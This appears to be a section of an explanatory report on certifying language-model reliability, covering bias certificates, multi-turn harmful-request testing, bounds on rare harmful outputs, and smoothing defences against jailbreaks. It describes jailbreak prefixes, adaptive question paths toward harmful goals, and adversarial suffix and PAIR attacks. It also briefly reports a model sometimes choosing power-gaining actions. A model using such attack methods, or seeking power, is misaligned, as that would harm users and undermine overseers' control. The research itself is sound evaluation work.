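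The table shows results for 250 sentences about professions, each with a male and a female version. The two middle columns are ordinary test scores, and the last two give the average lower and upper limits over 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Certified, random tokens | Certified, altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
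| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

GPT-4 looked almost perfect with the original jailbreak, but random alterations of the same jailbreak lowered its certified range to 80–96%, a drop that a test with one fixed text would have missed.

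The highest intervals depend as much on the sample size as on the models. The best possible two-sided interval is 93–100%, which a model gets if all 50 sets pass. A model that is biased once in 10,000 sets and one that is biased once in 200 would usually get the same certificate. The tested models are also several generations old, and some of the high scores came from refusals to answer, which the detector counted as unbiased.

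Larger prompt sets are harder to pass. Chaudhary and colleagues extended a second test, on racial stereotypes, from two groups to three. In this test, the detector reports bias if the model agrees with a stereotype about some groups but not others. Mistral's average interval for the noisy jailbreaks fell from 46–73% to 20–46%. Some of this drop may be due to randomness in the model's answers. A model that agreed with stereotypes at random half the time, whatever the group, would give mixed answers in 50% of two-prompt sets and 75% of three-prompt sets. To separate this randomness from bias, a tester could run control sets in which every prompt names the same group.

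### When earlier answers become part of the context

In a conversation, the model's answers become part of its later context. If the assistant replies to the remark about the train by asking where the customer is going, that question and her answer are in the context when the assistant decides about the refund. So the tester can't write out all the contexts in advance and has to sample whole conversations.

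Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, did this for dangerous requests. They started from 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write related but less explicit questions and kept 100. They then built a graph with the questions as points (nodes) and lines (edges) joining questions whose meanings were similar but not nearly identical.

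A random procedure picks a sequence of questions from this graph. The model answers each question with the whole conversation so far in its context, and GPT-4o judges every answer. The conversation counts as one failure if one or more answers reveal the harmful information. Each certificate used 50 conversations.

The study compared four procedures for choosing questions. One chose them at random and added jailbreaks to some of them. Another followed a path along the edges of the graph, and a third did the same but required the last question to be close to the harmful goal. The fourth adapted to the model's responses, tending to move closer to the goal when the model answered and further away when it refused. The table gives the median 95% interval over the 40 cybercrime goals for the probability of a harmful conversation.

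| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Path | Path ending near the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |

Jailbreaks were the most effective procedure against DeepSeek-R1 but the least effective against the other two models. Certifying Claude Sonnet 4 only on random questions with jailbreaks would give an upper bound of about 20% on its risk, while the adaptive procedure gives a lower bound of nearly 20%. On the chemical and biological goals, Claude's median interval was 0.1–10.6% under all four procedures, which corresponds to one harmful conversation in a sample of 50.

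To apply this to refunds, a tester would run each conversation twice, with and without the remark about the train, and compare the final decisions. Somebody has to write the customer's later messages, which may need to differ between the two runs if the assistant asks different questions. If another language model plays the customer, its version and instructions are part of the context distribution, so the certificate should state them.

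### Specifications as programs

A sentence such as "random tickets with random irrelevant remarks" leaves many details unspecified. *Lumos* introduces a programming language in which the tester writes the whole specification as a short program. The opening command sets the confidence level, the number of observations n and the statistical method. The lines after it produce one observation, and the last line returns the result. The software runs these lines n times from the same starting state and passes the n results to the statistical method.

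Contexts come from a graph whose nodes and edges carry text. For the conversations above, each node is a question. The program picks a question, then a random unused neighbour, then another, and adds each question and answer to the context. The last line checks whether the judge found every answer safe. The adaptive procedure differs only in how the program chooses the next neighbour.

The refund test fits the same pattern. Tickets and sentences would be nodes, and an edge would join a ticket to a sentence if the policy's owner considers that sentence irrelevant to that ticket. The program would pick a ticket and one of its neighbouring sentences, fill in one template with the sentence and another without it, run the assistant on both and return whether the decisions match. The edges make the owner's judgement about relevance explicit for every pair of ticket and sentence. For example, a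 remark about ten years of loyal custom could count as irrelevant to a ticket about a faulty product but not to one about a late return.

The language also supports methods for numerical scores, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score with a fixed range. But it's a poor choice for rare yes-or-no failures. For 0 flips in 300 pairs, it gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the flip rate, compared with 1.0% from Clopper–Pearson.

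*Lumos* reports that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave safe answers with a probability of at most 10% in driving scenarios that involved a right turn in rainy weather. It also reports, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. These figures apply only to the conditions tested, so they don't measure the share of unsafe answers in ordinary driving or the risk of a leak when ordinary users ask ordinary questions.

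For the email result, the researchers used *BEAVER*'s guaranteed bounds for each sampled prompt instead of judging single answers. This removes the error caused by randomness in the answers, but it requires access to more than the model's outputs.

### A certificate for one recommendation

All these certificates describe a distribution, and a clerk at the shop may only want to know whether to trust the assistant's answer about one pair of headphones. The reliance certificate of Vardi and Sedoc addresses this kind of question for choices between two options. It puts a recommendation through four tiers of tests:

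- The tester repeats the original prompt 10 times.
- The tester changes the wording but not the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which one is worse. There were about four such tests per prompt.
- The tester tries eight narrower versions of the situation. If the question was about managers, one version might be about HR managers.
- The tester tries eight broader or related situations, such as employees in general.

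A recommendation gets "no warrant" if it reverses in either of the first two tiers, "conditional warrant" if it first reverses in the third, and "basic warrant" if it first reverses in the fourth. If it never reverses, it gets "strong warrant". Reversals in the last two tiers show where the recommendation stops applying. They needn't be mistakes, because a different answer may be right for HR managers.

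The result is a category rather than a probability bound because the altered prompts come from a language model, not a stated distribution. Even if the eight broader situations were independent random draws, seeing no reversals would show only that the reversal rate was below 31%.

The categories still carry some information. Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 recommendation questions and had about 20 people make their own choice on each. People tended to agree more on questions where a model's recommendation fell in a stronger category, and the relationship was statistically significant for six of the models. But people can agree on a wrong answer, and the clerk can't use their agreement to work out how often a "strong" recommendation would reverse.

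A shop can bound the flip rate for one ticket by keeping the ticket fixed and drawing only the irrelevant sentence at random. Similarly, each certificate from Chaudhary and colleagues covers one set of prompts under many random prefixes. 300 pairs that all use the headphones ticket would bound its flip rate, but they would provide no evidence about any other ticket.

### Independent draws

The Clopper–Pearson calculation requires n independent observations, and a tester can easily overcount them. Suppose a tester picks 60 tickets and tries five sentences on each. This gives 300 pairs, but pairs that share a ticket may behave alike. In the worst case, each ticket flips with every sentence or with none, and the 300 pairs contain no more information than 60 independent pairs. The correct bound for 0 flips is then 4.9%, not 1.0%. Counting the turns of a conversation as separate observations causes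 the same problem.

Software can also make observations depend on each other. *Lumos* requires that every external tool, including the judge, carry nothing over from one observation to the next. If the judge is a language model, it must start a new session for each observation, and no part of the system may reuse stored answers. For the refund assistant, the tester would also have to clear any notes the assistant keeps about customers.

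Chaudhary and colleagues checked the Clopper–Pearson method by simulation. For 11 true probabilities between 0 and 1, they generated 1,000 sets of 50 independent results and computed an interval from each set. More than 95% of the intervals contained the true probability. This confirms the formula, but the simulation can't show whether real runs of a model are independent, because its results came from a random number generator.

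### A fixed model and fixed settings

If the provider replaces the model halfway through a test, the 300 pairs come from two models. The shop will use only the new one, for which it has 150 pairs. With 0 flips in those pairs, the upper bound on the new model's flip rate is 2.0% instead of 1.0%.

Changes to the sampling settings may matter less. Chaudhary and colleagues recomputed their certificates for Mistral 7B at different temperatures, using 100 sets of prompts, and found that the average bounds changed only slightly. But they tested only one model, and individual certificates can change even when the average barely does. The refund assistant's randomness also depends directly on the temperature, so its flip rate probably does too.

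The judge also has to stay the same during the test. A classifier with frozen weights does, but with a commercial model such as GPT-4o, the tester depends on the provider not changing it.

### Choosing among many certificates

The 95% applies only if the tester would have reported the certificate whatever the result. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of the system prompt, all with a true flip rate of 1.5%, and tests each on 300 pairs. Each version has about a 1% chance of showing no flips, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 19%. If one does, the developer could publish a bound of 1.0% for an assistant that flips 1.5% of the time. Rerunning a test until it gives a good result has the same effect.

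The developer could fix this by choosing a version using the first sample and certifying it on 300 new pairs. Alternatively, the developer could divide the 5% by 20, as with the significance tests in the previous section. Each version's bound is then computed at the 0.25% level, and 0 flips in 300 pairs gives a bound of 2.0%.

The same problem arises in large studies. Chaudhary and colleagues computed 750 certificates for each open model on the profession sentences. If each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is up to about 37. These errors have little effect on an average over all the certificates, but a sentence picked out as the worst or best is likely to look more extreme than it is.

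### An imperfect judge

Software can read the refund decision without error if the assistant writes a fixed label. If the assistant writes a letter to the customer instead, a judge has to determine whether two letters contain the same decision, and the Clopper–Pearson bound then applies to the rate at which the judge reports flips.

Let π be the true flip rate. Suppose that the judge catches a share s of the real flips (its recall) and wrongly reports a flip in a share f of the other pairs. The reported flip rate is then

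r = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (r − f) / (s − f).

If the judge reports 3 flips in 300 pairs, r is at most 2.6%. The bound on the true flip rate depends on the judge:

| Judge | Bound on the true flip rate |
|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 2.6% |
| Misses 10% of real flips, no false alarms | 2.8% |
| Misses 50% of real flips, no false alarms | 5.1% |
| Misses none, false alarms in 0.5% of other pairs | 2.1% |

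Missed flips make the original bound too low. False alarms only make it higher than necessary, so a tester who doesn't know the false-alarm rate can still use r/s as a safe upper bound. But false alarms can prevent even a perfectly stable assistant from getting a low bound. If the judge wrongly reports a flip in 2% of pairs, such an assistant would get about 6 reported flips in 300 pairs and an uncorrected bound of 3.9%.

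These corrections treat the judge's error rates as known, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Suppose people identify 40 real flips and the judge catches 20 of them. Its recall could plausibly be as low as 34%. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error for the recall and another 2.5% for the flip count, the bound for 3 reported flips rises to 8.6%. Finding 40 real flips is difficult when the assistant produces only a few in 300 pairs. The tester could create more by editing letters, but edited letters may be easier or harder to judge than real ones.

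Chaudhary and colleagues compared their bias detector with human judgement on 490 pairs of answers. When the detector flagged bias, people agreed 93% of the time, but it flagged only 50% of the pairs that people considered biased. If it misses half of the biased pairs, the lower bound of a certificate of 93–100% unbiased would fall to about 86%. The researchers accept that their bounds are probably too favourable to the models.

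They also argue that combining many observations often smooths out the detector's errors. This is true when the errors balance, but if the detector misses far more than it wrongly flags, more samples would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The detector can't have missed half of the biased answers from every model, either. Going by the average limits, it flagged between 58% and 78% of Mistral's answers under the altered jailbreaks. If it had missed half of the biased answers there, more than 100% of the answers would have been biased. Its recall must therefore have been higher for Mistral, and presumably lower elsewhere. A tester needs to measure the detector's errors on the same model and contexts that the certificate covers.

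### An average over the chosen distribution

Even if every assumption holds, the bound applies only to the average over the chosen distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues call their certificates average-case for this reason.

Some tickets may always flip even when the average flip rate is low, but a low average limits how common high flip rates can be. If the average is at most 1%, then at most 5% of draws can involve a pair of contexts that flips more than 20% of the time, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1%.

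A minority of customers can still face a much higher flip rate than the certified overall rate. Suppose that 5% of tickets involve a lost receipt. If 20% of those decisions flip and no others do, the overall flip rate is 1%. About 15 of the 300 pairs would involve lost receipts, and seeing no flips in those 15 would only show that their flip rate is below about 18%. If the shop cares about lost receipts, it should draw 300 pairs from those tickets alone and issue a separate certificate for them.

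The weights also matter if the tester uses most of the test runs on close calls, as the previous section suggested. If four-fifths of the sampled tickets are close calls but only a tenth of real tickets are, the sample's flip rate will probably be much higher than the rate customers experience. The tester can certify the two groups separately, then weight each bound by that group's share of real tickets. With bounds of 5% for close calls and 0.5% for the rest, the overall bound is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%. Since either bound could be wrong, each needs 97.5% confidence for the overall bound to have 95%.

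## How can rare outputs be bounded when sampling sees none?

A tester who sees no flips in 300 pairs can bound the flip rate at 1.0%, but some wrong decisions must be far rarer than that. Suppose the shop's policy forbids refunds on gift cards, and the assistant approves such a request once in a million runs. If a company runs the assistant for thousands of shops and gets a million of these requests a day, it would pay out one forbidden refund a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

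In 1,000 runs, a tester has a 0.1% chance of seeing any such approval. If none appears in n runs, the lower bound on the approval rate is zero and the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes 3 million runs without an approval. An assistant that approves once in ten million runs would pass this test 74% of the time. At a tenth of a cent per run, the test costs €3,000, which a company might pay once but not for each of a thousand contexts.

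One query is enough if the assistant answers with only a label and the tester can read token probabilities. The rest of this section assumes the assistant instead writes the customer a short letter, so an approval can take many wordings.

Tests on real models suggest that many requests have rare harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, at least one answer was judged harmful for 74.0% of them. A language model judged the answers, and even rare false alarms could greatly inflate this figure. If every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests.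 The false-alarm rate was probably lower, at least for Olmo-3-7B, where the judge found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the requests.

### Searching the tree of replies

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) treats all the replies to one prompt as a tree that starts from the empty reply and has a branch for every possible next token. The model gives each branch a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the exact probability of that text.

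Suppose a tester finds two different approving letters, which the assistant would write with probabilities 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷. The assistant then approves with probability at least 7 × 10⁻⁷. This lower bound needs no confidence level, and it holds however the tester found the letters, so the search can use clues that might be wrong. A bad clue only makes the bound lower. The clues here come from the model's latent space, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a text.

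1. The tester collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model.
2. The tested model reads these replies. At each layer, the tester subtracts the average internal state for the harmless replies from the average for the harmful ones, which gives a "harmful" direction.
3. A program scores each unfinished reply by how closely its internal states point in the harmful direction, adds a bonus for short texts, and multiplies the result by the text's probability.
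4. The program takes the text with the highest score and adds each of its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens. It then checks every resulting text. If one is harmful, the program adds its probability to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch.
5. Halfway through the budget, the program switches to completing the most promising texts, always adding the most probable token.

Stopping at step 4 is valid only if later words can't undo a violation, so a letter that promises a refund and then withdraws it would have to count as an approval.

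The table shows results at temperature 1 with 10 branches per step. Tree search and ordinary sampling each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. An experiment with ten combinations of settings took about an hour on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Model and request | Sampling, 95% interval | Tree search, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0–26% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0–5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
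| Llama 3.1 8B, ingredients of an explosive | 0–6.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 2.4–21% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 0.6–16% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, tree search gives a positive lower bound where sampling gives zero. But a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so only the size of the bound is informative. At a million requests a day, the bounds mean an average of at least one harmful reply every two or three days for Llama 3.2 3B and at least one in about 120,000 years for Phi-4.

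In the last two rows, sampling did find harmful replies, and its lower bounds were at least millions of times higher than those from tree search. So a tiny lower bound from tree search is no evidence that harmful replies are rare, and a tester should always run ordinary sampling too. The table's checks for harm were also crude word lists. The one for bank robbery included "gun" and "tunnel", so it would count a refusal that mentioned a gun as harmful.

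The method needs token probabilities and access to the model's internals, which in practice requires having the weights. It tightens only the interval's lower bound, so it can show that the assistant approves gift-card refunds too often, but it can't show that such approvals are rare enough.

Angell and colleagues use the same kind of direction to estimate the probability of harmful replies instead of bounding it. They push the model's internal states towards harmful replies, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model writes a reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000. The method matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around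 one in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average, but if the altered model rarely writes some kind of harmful reply that the original does write, most estimates will be too low.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query without adversarial intent could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A result for one wording of the gift-card request therefore may not hold for another.

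### Bounds on both sides

*BEAVER* explores the same kind of tree but always extends the most probable unfinished text. It tracks the total probability of finished replies that satisfy a rule, of finished replies that break it, and of everything still unresolved. The probability of a violation lies between the second total and the sum of the second and third.

In an example from the paper, an invented model answers a request to list files with a computer command, and the rule forbids certain dangerous commands. After eight evaluations of the model, the total probability is 0.58 for text that obeys the rule, 0.09 for text that breaks it, and 0.33 for text that is still unresolved. The probability of a violation therefore lies between 9% and 42%. The program stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, here 0.08. The paper proves that no method that extends one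 text at a time from an empty tree can reach a given tolerance with fewer evaluations.

The rule can be any deterministic check that reads only the finished reply, such as a search for forbidden strings, a code analyser, a classifier or a language model that always returns the same result for the same text. If later words can't undo a violation, the program can also check unfinished replies, which raises the lower bound in the example from 9% to 17%.

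Checking stability means comparing replies from two contexts, so stability isn't such a rule. But a tester can run *BEAVER* on each context and compare the intervals. If the approval probability for the headphones request is between 90% and 93% without the train and between 91% and 95% with it, the two probabilities differ by at most 5 percentage points. The shop would then have a bound for this pair of contexts that doesn't depend on a confidence level.

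The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and cut replies off at 16 or 32 tokens. For short replies containing an email address, the average interval was at most 4.3 percentage points wide. The interval was much wider for code and ordinary prose. For example, Qwen3-4B wrote toxic text with an average probability between 9% and 32%. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes on these longer tasks.

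Lowering the tolerance narrows the interval slowly. In the code task, Qwen3-4B's average unresolved probability was 39% at a tolerance of 0.01, 25% at 0.001 and 15% at 0.0001, and each tenfold reduction took about five times as many evaluations as the last. At this pace, getting the unresolved probability below one in a million would take about 25 more reductions. So *BEAVER* can give a very low upper bound only when the replies are short or highly predictable.

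The paper reports that *BEAVER* identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, where "risky" means that more than 10% of replies break the rule. But the sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it draws, which is slow when many wordings are possible. Counting violations among the samples would work much better. For example, if 68% of a model's replies are toxic, ten samples are usually enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 10%.

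*BEAVER* also tests its own version of Nazeri and colleagues' tree search with the same budget. On 50 toxicity prompts, the tree search identified 6 as risky for one model and 20 for another, compared with 8 and 47 for *BEAVER*'s method. Since the 10% threshold concerns common violations, this comparison doesn't show which method is better at finding rare ones.

Even these bounds depend on stable token probabilities. In repeated runs with identical settings, 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities.

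### Forecasting from the worst contexts

A shop that tests a model on 1,000 gift-card requests will probably miss the one most likely to be approved among next year's million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely the model is to approve that request. They measure each tested context's elicitation probability, the probability that the model shows a given behaviour in that context, and extrapolate from the highest values.

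The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of contexts with a score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

It fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n contexts, it sets S(ψ) to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts the result back into a probability. The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a large sample tend to follow one of three types of distribution, and a straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

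Here is an invented example for the gift-card requests, with the line drawn through just two points for simplicity.

| Number of contexts | Approval probability in the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The test values are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Under the assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of contexts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which here is two-thirds.

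To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. For each request, they could directly compute the probability that the model would produce a specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

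A second test is closer to the refund assistant. The researchers varied the system prompt and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the worse of two actions, such as one that gave it more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the worse action were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, which are those where no system prompt in the test sample had made the worse action more likely than the better one.

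The result is a forecast rather than a certificate because it assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, which ten points can't establish. The method gives no error range and assumes that future contexts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests requires a factor of a million.

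Jones and colleagues mostly used token probabilities. A tester who sees only outputs has to run every context many times, and the fit needs ten contexts in which the behaviour appears. If the assistant approves once in a million runs in every context, a few hundred runs per context will give the tester nothing to extrapolate from.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare probabilities from outputs alone by working up to the rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a long reply, a tenth of those produce a longer one, and so on for six stages, the final length has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the method creates new prompts by making small changes to those that produced the longest replies. The researchers used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often replies become extremely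 long. But whether a letter approves a refund is a yes-or-no decision, so the method would have no intermediate stages. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution over tokens, and the researchers say their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

### One context or many

| Method | Access | Result | Contexts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Token probabilities and internals | Guaranteed lower bound | One |
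| *BEAVER* | Token probabilities | Guaranteed lower and upper bounds | One |
| Jones and colleagues | Outputs, though token probabilities make it much cheaper | Forecast without an error range | Many, from the tested distribution |

*BEAVER*'s bounds can also be part of a certificate for many contexts, as in the email test from *Lumos*. *BEAVER* applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of risky prompts in a random sample and reports with 95% confidence that, for each of its five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its own email task were risky.

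This combination is good at showing that violations are common, but it can't show that they are extremely rare. Suppose *BEAVER* proves, for each of 300 randomly drawn gift-card requests, that the probability of approval is below one in a million. With 95% confidence, up to 1.0% of all gift-card requests could still be ones that the assistant always approves. The upper bound on the overall approval rate is therefore about 1%, and lowering it to one in a million would again take about 3 million requests.

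## Can a guarantee cover every context of a given kind?

A certificate based on random draws can hold even if the assistant goes wrong every time in a few contexts. A customer may come across one of these by chance or look for one on purpose. Some methods cover every context of a stated kind by changing the system so that none of them can alter the result by more than a known amount. The best known is randomised smoothing, which researchers first used on image classifiers.

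### A vote over damaged copies

For text, a simple form of randomised smoothing has three steps.

1. Software makes many copies of the text and hides each word behind a blank with probability β.
2. The model makes a decision on every copy.
3. The system returns the decision with the most votes.

If someone changes d words, the blanks cover all of them with probability β^d, and the copy then looks the same as one made from the original text. The changes can affect the vote only in the remaining copies, so no decision's share of the vote can move by more than 1 − β^d, whichever words they change and whatever they change them to.

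For example, the shop could hide 80% of the words in the headphones ticket. If the assistant approves 900 of 1,000 copies, the Clopper–Pearson method gives 95% confidence that the true share of approvals is at least 88%. Subtracting 1 − 0.8^d from this 88% gives the lowest share that any change of d words could produce.

| Words changed | Chance that all of them are hidden | Lowest possible share of approvals |
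|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% |

Approval keeps its majority after any two changes, but not necessarily after three, so the certified radius is 2. For a 50-word ticket and a 50,000-word vocabulary, this test covers about three trillion altered tickets.

The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to a single run of the assistant on the full ticket. Strictly, it applies only to a vote over an unlimited number of copies. If the true share of approvals is 52%, a vote over 1,000 copies still fails to produce a majority for approval about one time in ten. The shop would also have to pay for 1,000 runs per request.

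The example is also optimistic, because an assistant that sees only ten of the 50 words would probably escalate. Hiding fewer words makes the ticket easier to read, but the guarantee quickly disappears. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive d changes only if β^d is above one half, so a shop that hides half the words can't certify even one change. Chen, Wei and colleagues prove in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) that nobody can get a better bound from the vote share alone, so any improvement needs more information about the model.

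### What a million samples per request can certify

Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to safety detectors, which are language models that label requests as harmful or safe. They hid 10% of the tokens in each of 50 harmful requests, and a second model filled in the blanks before the detector read the text.

With so few hidden tokens, a majority vote can't certify anything. The system therefore labels a request harmful if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its copies. With this threshold, the average certified radius was 1.00 token for a detector built on Vicuna-7B and 2.00 for one built on GPT-4o. With thresholds of 10% and 50%, the average radius fell to zero.

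Such a low threshold keeps a harmful request flagged after a small change, but a harmless request may become flagged, because the proof allows one changed token to move the share of flags by up to 90 percentage points. A shop could use the same method to make sure that suspicious requests still go to a human, but not to make sure that approved requests stay approved.

The researchers drew a million samples per request, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. They may not have needed most of these samples. When they recomputed the radii as if they had drawn only 100,000 samples with the same results, the averages didn't change. With 10,000, the average radius for blanks fell from 1.64 to 1.39.

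Testing with attacks takes less work than the proof, but can't replace it. The strongest attack in the study broke almost all of the defences that don't use randomness. Defences with random noise still held for 62–88% of requests, but Chen and colleagues think this figure is far too favourable, because noise makes it hard for the attack program to identify changes that help.

They also estimated how many tokens someone could change before a request stopped being harmful. The average was 2.12, so a much larger radius would cover edits that should change the label. The average radius reached 2.76 when GPT-4o filled in the blanks. This extra stability isn't necessarily an improvement, because GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from the surrounding words even when the harmful part is gone.

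The radius was larger when the first ten tokens stayed visible and the noise covered only the rest of the request and some padding after it. For a Llama-3-8B detector, the average radius was 6.57 tokens with 25% hidden and 12.35 with 50% hidden. With everything after the tenth token hidden, the radius was infinite, since hidden text can't influence the detector. But later text can be important, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a request for bomb-making instructions that ends with "Do not answer this". A refund assistant that read only the first ten words would miss a customer's last line saying that the headphones work again.

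### SmoothLLM and its assumption about attacks

*SmoothLLM* (2023) uses a vote to stop jailbreaks in which an attacker adds a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. It randomly changes some characters in each of N copies of the prompt, runs the model on every copy, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply.

Its certificate relies on an assumption about the attack. A string is "k-unstable" if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change. Under this assumption, the chance α that a copy is harmless is at least the chance that k or more of the random changes land in the string. The vote stops the attack with probability

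Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it doesn't hold. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate didn't drop to zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

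They therefore weakened the assumption so that the jailbreak may still succeed with probability ε after k or more changes. If ε is 5%, the curve gives k = 6. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the system changes 24 at random. At least six changes land in the string about 98% of the time, so α is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives the defense a success probability above 99.99%.

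This figure depends on an assumption that the curve only weakly supports. The curve shows the average success rate across many attack strings, but the assumption has to hold for each string. Suppose that 5% of strings work however many characters change, and the rest always fail after six changes. The average success rate is then 5%, as the example requires, but adding more copies won't stop the strings that always work. The defence would therefore stop about 95% of attacks instead of 99.99%.

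The curve must also be refitted for each combination of model and attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request to make it more persuasive, withstands character changes better than meaningless strings do. Its success rate falls more slowly and levels off at a higher value. If that value is above ε, no k is large enough to bring the rate down to ε. The remark about the train would also survive character changes, because "I am writxng this from the trpin" is still readable.

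### CluCERT and its filter for meaning

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to keep the damaged copies readable. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. Software then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning using an embedding model, and keeps only the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 makes a decision on each remaining copy, and the radius depends on the margin between the two most common decisions.

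The filter raised the average radius from 1.51 to 1.58 words on film reviews, from 3.38 to 3.51 on news articles, and from 1.05 to 1.16 on math word problems. The method was also about 6.8 times faster than an earlier one in which a language model fills in blanks.

But synonyms weaken the proof because a synonym, unlike a blank, reveals a good deal about the word it replaced. If a customer changes "broken" to "scratched", the copies may contain "damaged" in one case and "scuffed" in the other, so replacing the word doesn't remove the change. The proof multiplies the largest possible shift in the vote by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which stands for how stable the replacement step is. Even the largest value, γ = 1, only gives the same bound as blanks, so the certificate assumes that synonyms carry no more of the change into the vote than blanks would.

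The radius also counts changes to the shortened text. One extra sentence in the original could alter which words the language model keeps, and so change several words of the shortened text at once. The proof that the filter increases the radius assumes that the filter raises the winning decision's share of the vote.

### Why counting words is a poor measure

| Study | Decision | Average certified radius |
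|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Whether a request is harmful | 2.0 tokens, or 3.8 characters |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Whether a request is harmful | 6.6 tokens, not counting the first ten |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a film review is positive | 1.6 words |
| Wang and colleagues | The topic of a news article | 3.5 words |
| Wang and colleagues | The answer to a mathematical problem | 1.2 words |

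An ordinary paraphrase falls far outside these radii. "My headphones came 12 days ago and one side is dead" and "One earpiece has stopped working on the headset I received 12 days ago" make the same complaint but differ in almost every position. The radii also cover only replacements. If a customer adds one word at the start of her ticket, every later word moves by one place, so nearly the whole ticket differs when compared position by position.

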